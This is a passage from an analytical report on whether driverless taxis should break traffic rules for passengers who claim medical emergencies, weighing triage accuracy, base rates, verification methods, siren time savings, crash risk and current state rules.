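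If Hawkins is right, Waymo can send an occupied car to a place its passengers did not choose, and could presumably send an unconscious passenger to a hospital the same way. Neuman's version shows only that staff can stop a car remotely, and neither version shows that they can make it drive faster.

Of the three companies, Tesla comes closest to describing flexible speeds. It designs its robotaxis to "safely adjust their speed to the flow of traffic". That could mean driving slightly over the limit when other cars do, or only slowing down in congestion. In both cases, the adjustment depends on traffic, not on the passenger's health.

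### Passengers who do not wake

Some passengers fall asleep and do not respond when the car arrives. Austin's police and firefighters call these incidents "sleepers". The city recorded 99 sleeper calls in Waymo's first nine months there (Carlson and Lung, *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls*, Bloomberg, 2026). Remote assistants speak through the car's speakers and check the interior cameras. If the passenger does not answer, company protocols often require the assistant to call 911.

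A remote assistant cannot shake a passenger awake as a taxi driver could, and a camera may not show whether the passenger is breathing. If the assistant cannot tell, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. Only about 3% of the calls, or roughly three out of 99, end with somebody going to hospital, according to a Bloomberg report carried by TTNews. Roger Patterson, a commander in the local ambulance service, told the city council that the calls tie up a lot of resources although most of these passengers need no further treatment.

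The 3% figure is an inexact measure of how many passengers were ill, because paramedics may treat someone in the car without needing to take them to hospital, and may take a very drunk passenger to hospital as a precaution. It does not measure how many passengers lie about emergencies, since a sleeping passenger has not claimed anything.

This is still a reason not to let the car speed just because a passenger is unresponsive. In the earlier example with invented figures, speeding became the safer choice once more than one claim in six was real. If the car treated every unresponsive passenger as an emergency, and the Austin cases that led to hospital trips were the real emergencies, only about one in 33 would be real. A passenger's description of chest pain is much better evidence than silence, but nobody has published figures on how often such descriptions are accurate in robotaxis.

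Ditto Kasendar, a Los Angeles passenger, fell asleep on a six-minute ride home. A remote assistant tried repeatedly to wake him through the speakers, then called 911. Firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after the trip ended. It is unclear from the report how much of that time passed before the call. Kasendar was fine, but a delay of that length could be fatal to a passenger whose heart had stopped. Earlier detection would have helped during that hour, but faster driving would not, because the car had already arrived.

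Austin officials said in a public meeting that San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025. San Francisco officials did not give Bloomberg any numbers, so this figure is second-hand. The companies do not publish statistics on sleeping passengers or medical emergencies during rides.

In a filing with California's transport regulator, Waymo says it provides more than 450,000 driverless trips a week in California, Arizona, Georgia and Texas. The Austin calls and the San Francisco incidents together come to about seven a week. Dividing the second number by the first would understate the risk per trip, because the trips cover four states and the incidents only two cities. It would also count sleeping passengers rather than medical emergencies. These figures therefore don't show how often a robotaxi passenger needs urgent care.

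### Births on the way to hospital

At least two passengers have given birth in Waymos, one in San Francisco in December 2025 and one in Phoenix. The San Francisco mother was already travelling to the University of California's medical center when she went into labor, according to Newser's *Woman Gives Birth in Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2025), so nobody had to redirect the car.

Fortune reports that the car and its passengers arrived safely. The car reached the hospital before the emergency services could reach it, so stopping at the roadside to wait for an ambulance would probably have delayed care. The case therefore supports letting the car continue to a nearby hospital, at least when the passenger is already on the way there, but it does not support speeding. Waymo describes its systems and processes as effective in a statement quoted in KTVU's *Baby born in a Waymo in San Francisco, autonomous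 vehicle company says*, but does not mention any change in how the car drove.

TTNews describes the Phoenix birth only as a similar situation, so its report adds little about what the car or staff did. Two births are also a poor guide to other emergencies. The news covers births in driverless taxis but probably not a passenger with chest pain who is discharged an hour later. Many births go well without immediate treatment, so a good outcome does not show that the response would have been fast enough for a heart attack.

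David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, argues that its cars can be safer in an emergency than a traditional taxi, because a taxi driver may not know how to respond. Waymo's staff can indeed contact 911 while the car keeps driving. But a taxi driver can see the patient directly, touch them and help them out of the car. Deciding which works better would require a comparison of what happened to similar patients in both kinds of taxi, and the companies have not published the data for one. A useful entry for each incident would include:

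- what the passenger or the remote assistant reported, and when;
- when the car stopped or reached the hospital;
- when an ambulance arrived, or would have arrived;
- what the hospital found.

### How an ambulance crew reaches the passenger

If an ambulance crew drives behind a moving Waymo with lights flashing, the car should pull over when it finds a safe place. Opening a door then keeps it from driving off. If the doors are locked, the crew can ask Waymo to unlock them remotely or, if there is no time, break a window. On a Zoox that has not crashed, a button on the outside normally opens the doors.

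Tesla's cars also pull over for an emergency vehicle with its lights and siren on. The car then parks, lowers its front windows and connects the crew to a Tesla representative, who can unlock the doors.

These differences can delay emergency crews. Tom Dwiggins, fire chief of Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, told Bloomberg that firefighters on a four-minute response cannot look up which company's vehicle they are facing and how it works. Dwiggins wants one standard approach for all companies. This would make stopping for an ambulance a better alternative to speeding, since the crew would not have to work out how to open the car before treating the patient.

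If Tesla's staff cannot move a robotaxi that is in a dangerous position, a uniformed responder can show a badge or official identification to a camera on the side of the car. A Tesla representative checks it and can then let the responder drive. A company could use a similar check to confirm the identity of a paramedic who approves an emergency trip, though the decision about the patient would still depend on the paramedic's medical judgement.

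This fallback needs a car that a person can drive. Tesla's newer Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, according to *Tesla’s Cybercab is live in Austin* (2026), from the trade site MarketScale. The article reports that passengers can ask the car to pull over with the touchscreen, the app or an overhead button. In imminent danger, pulling the mechanical door release can also end the trip and make the car stop in its lane. Stopping there may be right for a fire, but for a patient with chest pain it could leave the car blocking the ambulance's route.

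### State rules on emergency response plans

EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas introduced its new rules after robotaxis blocked first responders. In one case, according to Axios' *Texas Testbed* (2026), a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. The rules therefore deal mainly with how robotaxis affect emergency crews, and much less with passengers who fall ill.

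Since 28 May 2026, companies have needed state authorization to run driverless vehicles commercially in Texas. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles lists the conditions on its page *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. A company must give the Department of Public Safety a plan that explains how first responders should interact with its vehicles. It must also acknowledge that the vehicles carry a recording device, can obey state traffic law, and can reach a safe state if the driving system fails.

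The Texas Department of Public Safety publishes the plans on its page *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which lists 18 of them from 16 companies, including Waymo, Zoox and Tesla. California has similar documents. Zoox's interaction plan covers Foster City and San Francisco, and Waymo has issued its *California Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2024). A state could require these plans to include a procedure for sick passengers, covering matters such as who calls 911, when the car should stop and when it may continue to a hospital.

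The Texas conditions include no explicit exception for medical emergencies. A company might argue that a car with an emergency mode is still capable of obeying traffic law, since it does so on every other trip. The company could still get a traffic ticket, because driverless vehicles in Texas are subject to the same traffic laws as any other vehicle.

Losing the authorization is a separate risk. According to TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), the department may act only if a vehicle is operating in a way that could cause serious bodily injury, including injury that creates a substantial risk of death. The 9.5-minute trip through two red lights would probably meet that test. The 11-minute trip might not on an empty road, but it could outside a school. Texas requires a device that lets investigators retrieve information after a collision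 or traffic incident, so the department would have some evidence of how the car had driven. Evidence of whether the passenger had needed the hospital would have to come from another source.

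## Checking whether a claimed emergency is real

A check on emergency claims works like a diagnostic test. If it accepts a claim, the car may drive faster, but it can accept false claims and reject real ones. Its sensitivity is the share of real emergencies it accepts, and its specificity is the share of false claims it rejects. The share of accepted claims that are real depends on both of these and on the base rate, which is the share of all claims that are real.

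The measurements below come from ambulance services, hospitals and experiments on drivers, not from robotaxi passengers, so applying them to a robotaxi is an inference.

### How the base rate changes the result

Suppose that passengers make 1,000 emergency claims, that 5% of them are real, and that a check accepts 90% of the real claims and rejects 90% of the others. The check would accept 45 of the 50 real claims and 95 of the 950 others, so only about 32% of the 140 accepted claims would be real.

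Such a check could still be good enough to justify speeding. With the invented crash and delay figures used earlier, speeding is safer when more than one claim in six is real. Without a check, one claim in 20 is real, so the car should keep to the limit. The check raises that share to almost one in three among accepted claims, which makes the faster 11-minute trip the safer choice, although most of the speeding cars carry nobody who needs it.

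If its mistakes were independent of the first check's, a second check of the same accuracy would raise the share of accepted claims that are real to about 81%, but the two checks together would reject 19% of real emergencies. However, two people who question the same passenger would probably make many of the same mistakes.

Ambulance services tolerate many false alarms because a call-taker who wrongly refuses a request may leave the patient with no help at all. A robotaxi company has reason to tolerate fewer, because a patient whose claim fails the check can still get help lawfully, with a delay of 3 minutes in the chest-pain case.

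### How well emergency call-takers judge urgency

*Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system* (Nicoletta, Robitaille-Fortin and colleagues, 2025) compared the priorities given to 96,099 ambulance dispatches around Quebec City with what paramedics decided when they saw the patients. Call-takers ask scripted questions, and the answers determine the priority. They gave an urgent priority to 94.5% of the patients whom paramedics then judged urgent, but also to 75% of the others. Paramedics agreed with only about a quarter of the urgent priorities.

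The system has three urgent levels: P0 for immediate threats to life, P1 for emergencies such as a heart attack or stroke, and P3 for patients who are urgent but stable. A robotaxi company could unlock extra speed only for the higher levels. The counts in the study show what that would do:

| Levels that unlock speed | Sensitivity | Specificity | Urgent among accepted calls in Quebec | Real among accepted claims if 5% of all claims are real |
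|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | 7% | 98% | 49% | 17% |
| P0 and P1 | 68% | 66% | 34% | 10% |
| P0, P1 and P3 | 94% | 25% | 24% | 6% |

If 5% of claims are real, accepting all three levels is hardly better than having no check. With the strictest setting, the share of accepted claims that are real only just reaches one in six, and the check rejects 93% of the urgent patients.

The organisation behind the question system disputes that the Quebec call-takers made so many mistakes. In *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error*, Scott, Clawson and colleagues (2025) object that the study treats three different priority levels as one. They also argue that a patient who turns out to be stable may still have needed a prompt examination, because nobody could have known the outcome from a telephone call. This is a fair defence of sending the ambulance, but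 it also means that a call-taker's "urgent" often means only that somebody should examine the patient soon, which is a weaker reason for a taxi to endanger other people.

The paramedics' decisions are an imperfect standard too, since the researchers had no hospital diagnoses to compare them with. Outside Quebec, a Finnish study, *Differences between the dispatch priority assessments of emergency medical dispatchers*, found that in 22 of 26 categories of call, at most half of the urgent dispatches were urgent on arrival.

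### Chest pain by telephone

The Quebec call-takers gave an urgent priority to all 11,183 chest-pain calls, and paramedics judged 30% of them urgent. If this priority unlocked permission to break traffic rules, every passenger who reported chest pain would get that permission.

According to Scott and colleagues, the designers' own standard response is more cautious and sends an ambulance without lights and siren to a patient aged 35 or over who has chest pain, breathes normally and has no other symptoms. A robotaxi that sped for this patient would be responding more urgently than the ambulance. Clammy skin, reduced alertness or a history of heart attack would raise the response to lights and siren, so a robotaxi's remote assistant could ask about those first.

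Manten, Melessen and colleagues (2026), in *Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score for telephone triage*, followed 280 people who rang a Dutch out-of-hours doctors' service with chest pain. Within six weeks, 36 of them (12.9%) had died or needed urgent hospital treatment for a related condition. The usual questions put 97.2% of these 36 in the urgent group, along with 80.3% of the other callers. A short scoring rule based on age, medical history and the type of pain put fewer of the other callers in the urgent group (72.1%), but also only 88.9% of the 36.

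The 12.9% figure may be too high for chest pain in general, because only 22% of eligible callers completed the study and their symptoms were more worrying than those of the other eligible callers. *More emergency patients presenting with chest pain* similarly found that about one in ten patients whom Danish ambulances brought to hospital with chest pain had had a heart attack.

These studies make the assumed base rate of 5% easier to interpret. If 40% of all claims were honest and 13% of those were serious, about 5% of claims would be real. Even if nobody lied, most claims of chest pain would be false alarms. The studies provide little evidence about lying, because most of the people in them had real symptoms. A call-taker's specificity against invented symptoms could be higher or lower.

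### Cardiac arrest and stroke

Call-takers are much better at recognising a cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) analysed 169,049 emergency calls in Copenhagen, where dispatchers are nurses and paramedics with six weeks of extra training. The dispatchers recognised 77.5% of cardiac arrests, with a specificity of 99.6%. English call handlers did about as well in *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest*, recognising 72.8% with a specificity of 99.4%.

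The Copenhagen figures also show the effect of a low base rate. Only 0.7% of the calls concerned a cardiac arrest, so even with a specificity of 99.6%, dispatchers were right in 56% of the cases where they suspected one. At a base rate of 5%, they would be right in 91% of such cases with the same accuracy.

But a cardiac arrest is a poor reason to speed. The patient is unconscious, so someone else has to make the claim, and that person can do more good with chest compressions and a defibrillator than by getting to hospital slightly sooner. Blomberg and colleagues say these early steps have the greatest potential effect on the outcome. Compressions would be hard to perform in a fast-moving car, so stopping to meet an ambulance may well be better.

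Treatment to restore blood flow after a stroke works better the sooner it starts, but strokes are harder to recognise by telephone. *LiVE-STROKE* (Rischel, Iversen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier figures for Copenhagen, where dispatchers recognised 64% of strokes on the emergency line and 25% on the out-of-hours line. Dispatchers interviewed for *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls* found dizziness, confusion and altered behaviour hard to distinguish from signs of less urgent conditions. They also said that strict time targets kept them from gathering the information they needed.

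### Software that listens to the call

Blomberg and colleagues tested whether software could help dispatchers recognize cardiac arrests. Their program analyzed the conversation during each call and estimated, every second, how likely a cardiac arrest was. When it detected a likely cardiac arrest, it showed the dispatcher an alert in a random half of the calls and hid the alert in the rest.

Across all the calls, the program identified 85.0% of cardiac arrests and the dispatchers 77.5%. In the trial it was also about 20 seconds faster. But dispatchers recognised 93.1% of arrests with its alerts and 90.5% without them, which was not a significant difference. They may have had good reason to be sceptical, because only 17.8% of the program's suspected arrests were real. Its specificity was 97.4%, about two points below the dispatchers', but so few of the calls were arrests that this gap produced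 thousands of extra false alarms.

Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, built a model that detects strokes from a transcript of the call and the patient's medical history and prescriptions. It reached a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 80%. Just over half of the calls it flagged were strokes, but the researchers had put together a test set in which 23% of calls were strokes. If only 5% were, about 17% of the flagged calls would be strokes.

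*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviews research up to August 2026 and includes 18 studies. Only two were randomised trials, and those showed no consistent improvement. None of the 11 studies that developed a model tested it on independent data from elsewhere. Only two of the 18 used large language models as their main model, and the Copenhagen trial took place in 2018 and 2019, so this research is weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 could do. A company could test one of those models on recorded calls whose outcomes are known.

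### Letting a clinician see the patient

A robotaxi has cameras inside, so a clinician could see the patient as well as listen. In *Video Streaming or Telephone Communication During Emergency Medical Services Dispatch Calls*, Gude, Valentin and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial in Denmark that used callers' smartphones for video. Ten dispatchers had instructions to use video on every call, and ten used only the telephone. Together they handled 18,745 calls.

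The video group sent ambulances at the highest urgency for 33.3% of calls, compared with 38.4% in the telephone-only group, and the 30-day death rate was 2.7% in both groups. Video also seems to have made the decisions slightly more accurate, since the urgency of the ambulance's journey to the patient matched that of its journey to hospital in 47.4% of cases, compared with 43.5% by telephone alone.

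Video can probably do more than these differences suggest, because dispatchers connected it in only 45.6% of the calls in the video group. Unsuitable phones and trouble with the text-message link caused most of the failed attempts, and a built-in camera would avoid both. However, nobody can move a fixed camera closer to the patient's face.

Video can raise the assessed urgency of a call as well as lower it. In an English project described in *Video livestreaming from medical emergency callers’ smartphones to emergency medical dispatch centres*, clinicians moved more than half of the calls to a higher priority after seeing the patient. Nobody outside the project checked whether the clinicians were right.

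Video is of limited use unless the clinician knows what to look for. Rischel and colleagues reviewed 550 video calls about possible strokes in which dispatchers had no set procedure for the examination. Dispatchers properly tested both the face and the limbs for weakness in only 16% of the calls. They detected 58% of strokes, and 16% of their suspected strokes were real.

A set procedure might change this considerably. In the simulation study *Recognition of stroke symptoms indicative of anterior circulation large-vessel occlusion*, 48 members of the public examined people acting out strokes while a dispatcher guided them step by step. The dispatchers identified weakness in one arm with 92% accuracy by telephone and 97% by video. Actors show clearer symptoms than many patients, so accuracy would be lower with real patients, but asking a passenger to smile and raise both arms takes little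 time.

### Heart rate and breathing sensors

A sensor in the car could check a passenger's vital signs without the passenger having to answer questions. Some systems use a camera to detect the slight changes in skin colour that each heartbeat causes, and others use radar to detect chest movement. Researchers have developed both mainly for monitoring drivers, who sit upright in a known position, whereas a sick passenger may be lying across the back seat.

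Moving cars make the measurement harder. *PhysDrive* (2025) contains recordings from 48 drivers on the road, with changes in light, movement, road surface and type of car. It notes that vibration and reflections from the interior can disturb radar. *Optimize-at-Capture* (2026) tries to improve camera readings by adjusting the exposure while the car is moving. *Contactless pulse rate assessment* (2025), which tested healthy people in a driving simulator, cites earlier findings that one camera method was less accurate in dim light or when people moved their heads a lot. A robotaxi carrying a frightened patient at night could have all of these problems at once.

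Even a perfect reading of a passenger's pulse and breathing would miss many emergencies. The Quebec paramedics consider an adult unstable with a pulse below 50 or above 150 beats a minute, or with fewer than 8 or more than 36 breaths a minute, and a sensor could check those limits. But the paramedics also look for sudden paralysis, confusion, severe headache and chest pain in patients over 35, any of which can occur with a normal pulse and normal breathing.

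Patients with serious conditions often look well. All 280 chest-pain patients in the study by Manten and colleagues were alert when they called, including the 36 who went on to have a serious event. Iversen and colleagues report that 87.5% of stroke patients were awake when they reached hospital. A normal reading should therefore never be a reason to reject a claim. A fast pulse is weak evidence for a claim, because it may also come from stress about something like being late for a flight.

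Sensors are better suited to detecting a heart that has stopped. In *Automated cardiac arrest detection using wrist-derived photoplethysmography during withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment*, a wrist sensor detected cardiac arrest in all 23 patients being taken off life support and gave one false alert in 172.5 hours. 96% of its alerts were correct, but that figure is high partly because every patient in the test group had a cardiac arrest.

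A robotaxi fleet would have a far lower base rate. Suppose it gives 500,000 rides a week, as in the earlier invented example, and each lasts 15 minutes. At one false alert every 172.5 hours, those 125,000 hours of rides would produce about 725 false alerts a week. An alert like this could prompt a remote assistant to speak to the passenger, but the car should not be allowed to speed on the alert alone.

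### Accepting the claim now and checking later

Hospitals face a similar choice when a doctor urgently needs the records of a patient who isn't listed as theirs, and many computer systems let the doctor in. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes this "break-the-glass" access: the clinician overrides the normal restriction and must give a reason, the system logs the event automatically, and somebody reviews it afterwards. A robotaxi doing the same would accept the claim at once, apply the speed cap, and ask for evidence the next day.

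Experience in Norway suggests that such an override can become routine. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a study in which 12,298 health workers, about 45% of all users, had opened records by authorising themselves. They had done so for roughly half of 100,000 patient records. This access was not necessarily improper, because the normal permissions may have been too narrow for everyday work. But when people use an exception that often, reviewers can hardly examine each case and can easily miss an unjustified one.

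Automatic monitoring can help find false emergency claims. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* reports that a large academic medical centre's system flagged 444 employees in seven months of 2018 for opening records of patients they were not treating. About half of them, chosen at random, received a warning email the same night. The emails show that a review can begin within hours, but the figure of 444 does not measure misuse of an emergency override, because these employees had no permission to open the records. A robotaxi company could similarly flag accounts that make repeated emergency claims, or trips where the passenger did not go into the hospital.

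Later checks are less likely to deter misuse in driverless cars than in hospitals. A hospital can discipline its staff, who want to keep their jobs, whereas a passenger may never use the service again. The harm can also be worse, because a speeding car can kill someone before any review starts, while a wrongly opened record harms the patient's privacy. Later checks are therefore a reasonable addition to a low cap, but a weak substitute for checking before the car runs a red light.

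A company could estimate what share of emergency claims are real by recording claims for a year without letting the car break any traffic rules. It would drive those passengers to hospital within the law and ask their permission to find out what the doctors diagnosed. The estimate would probably be too high, because passengers would have more reason to make false claims once a claim made the car faster.

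### False emergency calls and penalties

Calls to Europe's emergency number, 112, give a rough idea of how people use an emergency service that anyone can reach. The European Commission (2024) reports that the share of false calls varies widely between countries and reaches 72% in Portugal. In Malta, 48% of calls in 2025 (184,693 of 384,468) were inappropriate, false or abandoned, according to Malta Daily's *Over 384,000 Emergency 112 Calls Were Made In 2025*.

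Most of these callers were probably not lying about an illness. In Latvia, 43% of calls were not emergencies, and BB.lv's *Taxi, Cat in a Tree and 'What Time Is It'* (2026) mentions callers who had lost their keys, reported seals on the beach or wanted to know when an ambulance would arrive. The figures are therefore a poor estimate of how many robotaxi passengers would make false claims. Callers to 112 also gain little from a false call, while a robotaxi passenger would get a faster trip.

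Romania refers abusive emergency calls to the police, who identify and penalise the callers. Stiripesurse.ro's *STS* reports 2,262,177 abusive calls in 2025, about 10% fewer than in 2024. The threat of a penalty may not have caused the fall, and abusive calls seem to remain a large problem despite it.

Penalties might work better in a robotaxi, because the company usually knows whose account booked the ride. But they could discourage people from reporting an emergency when they are unsure whether their symptoms are serious. In the study by Manten and colleagues, 87% of the callers with chest pain had no serious event, but it was still sensible for them to call. A company or court should therefore penalise only claims that the passenger knew to be false, although proving that the passenger knew is much harder than proving that the claim was wrong.

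### The cost in time, privacy and fairness

How much a check delays the passenger depends on what the car does in the meantime. If the car in the chest-pain case waits at the kerb, each minute of checking removes one of the 3 minutes that capped speeding would save. If it drives towards the hospital within the limit, each minute removes only about 13 seconds of that saving, assuming the saving is spread evenly along the 14-minute trip.

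| Check | Time (min) | Saving if the car drives meanwhile (min) | Saving if the car waits (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button press alone, with or without a later audit | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Recognising a cardiac arrest by telephone | 1.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Dispatcher's decision by telephone | 3.2 | 2.3 | −0.2 |
| Dispatcher's decision with video | 3.7 | 2.2 | −0.7 |

The times are averages from the Copenhagen and Danish video trials. A car that waited for either kind of full decision before leaving would reach the hospital later than one that set off at once and kept to the speed limit. The check should therefore happen while the car is moving, so that even a video check reduces the possible time saving by less than a minute. Some checks would take much longer than average. In the small Spanish simulation *Telephone-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation in a simulated environment*, recognising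 a cardiac arrest took from 50 seconds to nearly four minutes.

Better checks also tend to require more private information. Iversen and colleagues' stroke model uses a national identification number to find the patient's hospital records and prescriptions, so a passenger would have to give that number to a taxi company or an ambulance service. Sensors that measure every passenger's pulse would collect health data on thousands of healthy people for each one who fell ill. A video link that opens only after a passenger claims an emergency is less intrusive. The Danish trial stored no video, which protects patients but would leave auditors with no footage to review. A company could keep recordings only from trips on which the car exceeded the speed limit, and delete them after the review.

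Checks that rely on conversation can fail people who cannot speak or be understood. The Danish dispatchers cited a communication problem, such as a language barrier, in 43% of the cases where they gave a reason for not attempting video. The evidence that such barriers lead to worse decisions is mixed. In the stroke calls that Rischel and colleagues reviewed, dispatchers recognised the stroke in ten of the 14 patients with a language barrier, a higher share than among stroke patients overall, but this sample is too small to show that the barrier does no harm. In the Norwegian data, trouble speaking was the only symptom linked to better handling of the call, presumably because dispatchers know it as a sign of stroke.

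*Emergency call utilization over a 10-years period* cites Danish research in which "unclear problem" was among the deadliest categories that dispatchers recorded. A remote assistant who cannot understand a passenger should therefore not treat the confusion as evidence against the claimed emergency. Silence alone is weak evidence of an emergency, as the Austin calls about sleeping riders suggest. In both situations, the assistant can call an ambulance and send the car towards a hospital within the speed limit while an interpreter or a clinician joins the call.

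## Minutes saved and crashes caused by faster driving

Even if a passenger's emergency claim passes every check, speeding is justified only if the benefit to patients of arriving sooner outweighs the added danger to everyone on the road. Nobody has measured either effect for robotaxis. The nearest evidence comes from ambulances, whose crews routinely break traffic rules, and from private cars that take injured people to hospital.

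### Time saved by lights and sirens

*Time savings associated with lights and siren use by ambulances* (Shekhar and Clement, 2024) pooled nine studies that timed the same routes with and without lights and sirens. Using them saved an average of 2.7 minutes (95% confidence interval: 1.7 to 3.7 minutes). Most of the studies were small and fairly old.

How much time a siren saves depends heavily on the setting. In a city of 46,000 people, 50 siren transports were only 43.5 seconds faster on average than an ambulance driving the same routes without a siren, according to *Is ambulance transport time with lights and siren faster than that without?*. An urban service described in *Time saved with use of emergency warning lights and sirens* reached callers in 4.46 minutes on average with sirens and 7.48 minutes without. Transfers between hospitals take longer, so sirens can save more time. In *The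 Effect of Lights and Sirens on Critical Care Transport Time*, the median transfer took 33 minutes with sirens and 41 without. That saving was greatest in rush hour, when a siren has the most traffic to clear but an ordinary taxi would have the least room to speed.

### How often the saved minutes change treatment

*Utilization of Warning Lights and Siren Based on Hospital Time-Critical Interventions* compared 112 siren transports with a private car driven at the same time of day on the same day of the week. The ambulances were 2.62 minutes faster. Five patients (4.5%) received urgent treatment that only the hospital could give, but none received it within the time the siren had saved. This is a strict test, because a patient treated ten minutes after arrival may still benefit from arriving 2.62 minutes sooner.

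*Lights and Siren Transport and the Need for Hospital Intervention* (Bertholet, Pasquier and colleagues, 2020) used a looser test in Lausanne, Switzerland, and got a very different result. Of 67 patients without injuries who arrived by siren transport, 40 (60%) received a time-critical treatment within 15 minutes of arrival. Nearly half of the 67 were on a "fast track" for heart attack, stroke or cardiac arrest, which hospital doctors had approved while the patient was still on the way. A doctor had therefore assessed these fast-track patients before they arrived, whereas a robotaxi would start with a passenger's own description.

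*Prehospital Use of Lights and Sirens in Stroke* (Wham, Nicke and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,161 stroke patients at 30 US hospitals. The median trip took 9.0 minutes with sirens and 12.5 without, but crews chose when to use them, so the two groups of trips were not alike. After adjustment for other differences, siren patients had a brain scan about 10 minutes after arrival, compared with 20 for the others. But they did not receive clot-dissolving drugs or surgical clot removal significantly sooner after arrival, and they were in no better condition when they left hospital.

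Those treatment times are measured from arrival at the hospital, so they leave out the minutes saved on the road. A patient who arrives three minutes earlier and then waits as long is treated three minutes earlier. The study is therefore weak evidence that the saved minutes were useless, but it suggests that any benefit was small.

### Crashes with and without sirens

*Is Use of Warning Lights and Sirens Associated With Increased Risk* (Watanabe, Patterson and colleagues, 2018) is the largest study of the risk. It used US national records for 2016 and counted a crash whenever a crew recorded that one had delayed the ambulance.

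| Phase | Crashes per 100,000 without sirens | With sirens |
|---|---|---|
| Driving to the patient | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Taking the patient to hospital | 7.0 | 17.1 |

Trips to hospital with sirens had about one extra crash per 9,900 trips compared with trips without them. After adjustment for type of service, location and time of day, the odds of a crash were 2.9 times as high with sirens.

The count leaves out minor crashes that caused no delay, as well as collisions that an ambulance causes between other vehicles, for example when a driver swerves to make way. *Joint Statement on Lights & Siren Vehicle Operations* (Kupas, Zavadsky and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey that estimated about four of these collisions for every crash involving the emergency vehicle. More than a dozen emergency-care and fire-service organisations sponsored the statement, which recommends sirens only when the time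 saved is likely to affect the patient's outcome.

Estimates from other places vary. *Potentially Critical Driving Situations During “Blue-light” Driving* cites German figures in which fatal crashes occur at four times the normal rate and serious injuries at eight times. *Medical fitness to drive, emergency service vehicles and crash risk* cites a fivefold crash rate in Denver, but also one study in which the risk of injury and death was higher in normal driving than in emergency driving.

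Where crashes happen matters for the choice between the two fast trips in the chest-pain case. Kupas and colleagues report that ambulances crash more often at intersections and traffic signals than similar-sized vehicles do. In a survey they cite, 80% of the crashes that ambulance workers reported were side-on. Side-on crashes are the kind to expect when a vehicle runs a red light, as the robotaxi would do twice on the 9.5-minute trip.

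### Why a taxi may save less and risk more

An ambulance saves time largely because other drivers get out of its way. A robotaxi could save time only by driving faster, and it would be stuck behind any car that kept to the limit.

Ordinary drivers save little time by speeding. Fortune (2026) reports a US study in which keeping to the limit would have added about 54 seconds to an average day's driving of 28.6 miles. The researchers simulated 120 million recorded trips without speeding, according to Scientific American. *Speeding in urban environments* tracked 106 drivers for five weeks and found an average saving of 26 seconds a day. These drivers sped only part of the time (about 12% in the US study), so speeding throughout an emergency trip could save more.

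The estimate of 3 minutes saved in the chest-pain case is still optimistic. A 14-minute trip at a constant 50 km/h would take 10 minutes at 70 km/h. The example's 11-minute trip therefore includes some waiting, but it is only possible if the car can drive at 70 km/h almost everywhere else. If traffic let the car speed over only half the route, it would save about 1.5 minutes. It may also speed towards a red light and then have to wait there, which adds risk without saving time.

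Crash rates for vehicles using sirens could be too low or too high for a speeding robotaxi. Without a siren to warn them, a pedestrian who expects traffic at 50 km/h may step out in front of a car doing 70, or a driver may pull out of a side road. But other drivers would not swerve to make way for the robotaxi, and it has no driver who could be tired or frightened.

### Private cars compared with ambulances

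Several studies have compared injured people who came to hospital by private car with those who came by ambulance. These studies can inform the choice between driving on and waiting for an ambulance, but they don't show whether speeding helps, because none of them measured it.

The best-known result comes from *Association of Prehospital Mode of Transport With Mortality in Penetrating Trauma* (2018), which covered 103,029 people with gunshot or stab wounds in large US cities. After adjustment for differences between patients, those who came by private car had 0.38 times the odds of death of those who came by ambulance. Before adjustment, 2.2% of private-car patients and 11.6% of ambulance patients died, according to HealthLeaders.

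*Temporal Trends in Mortality from Gunshot Wounds* (Muller, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared ambulance and private-car transport for 355,913 gunshot patients from 2007 to 2021. The adjusted odds of death for patients taken by ambulance were 2.2 times those for patients taken by private car in the first three years and 1.6 times in the last three. The decline was not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether better ambulance care narrowed the gap.

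The obvious explanation is that the ambulance patients were already closer to death. In Muller and colleagues' data, 9% of them arrived with no measurable blood pressure, compared with 2% of those who came by car. The researchers adjusted for this and for a standard injury score, but the score gives equally severe leg and chest wounds the same rating, although surgeons can control bleeding from a leg much more easily. The data also exclude people who died at a hospital without a trauma centre, where a frightened relative might take a patient.

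In the German data analyzed in *Effect of private versus emergency medical systems transportation in trauma patients*, 13.2% of ambulance patients and 5.0% of privately transported patients died. Injury severity alone predicted death rates of 12.4% and 5.9%, so it explains most of the gap. Nearly all of these patients had blunt injuries, such as those from falls and crashes, so the result does not directly contradict the American one.

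A Swedish study of severe gunshot and stab injuries, *Prehospital transportation of severe penetrating trauma victims in Sweden*, found no significant difference in deaths, but only six of the people who came by private car died. In Philadelphia, police often take gunshot victims to hospital themselves. *Association of Police Transport With Survival Among Patients With Penetrating Trauma* (Winter, Hynes and colleagues, 2021) found that patients with similar injuries died within 24 hours at similar rates whether they came by police car or ambulance.

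Together, these studies make it plausible that someone with a stab wound is no worse off staying in the taxi. They provide little evidence about chest pain, as Michael Wandling, who worked on the 2018 study, pointed out. An ambulance crew can often treat a heart emergency on the spot but usually cannot repair a gunshot wound.

### How much a minute matters

The value of a saved minute depends on whether the treatment the patient needs is in the hospital or in the ambulance.

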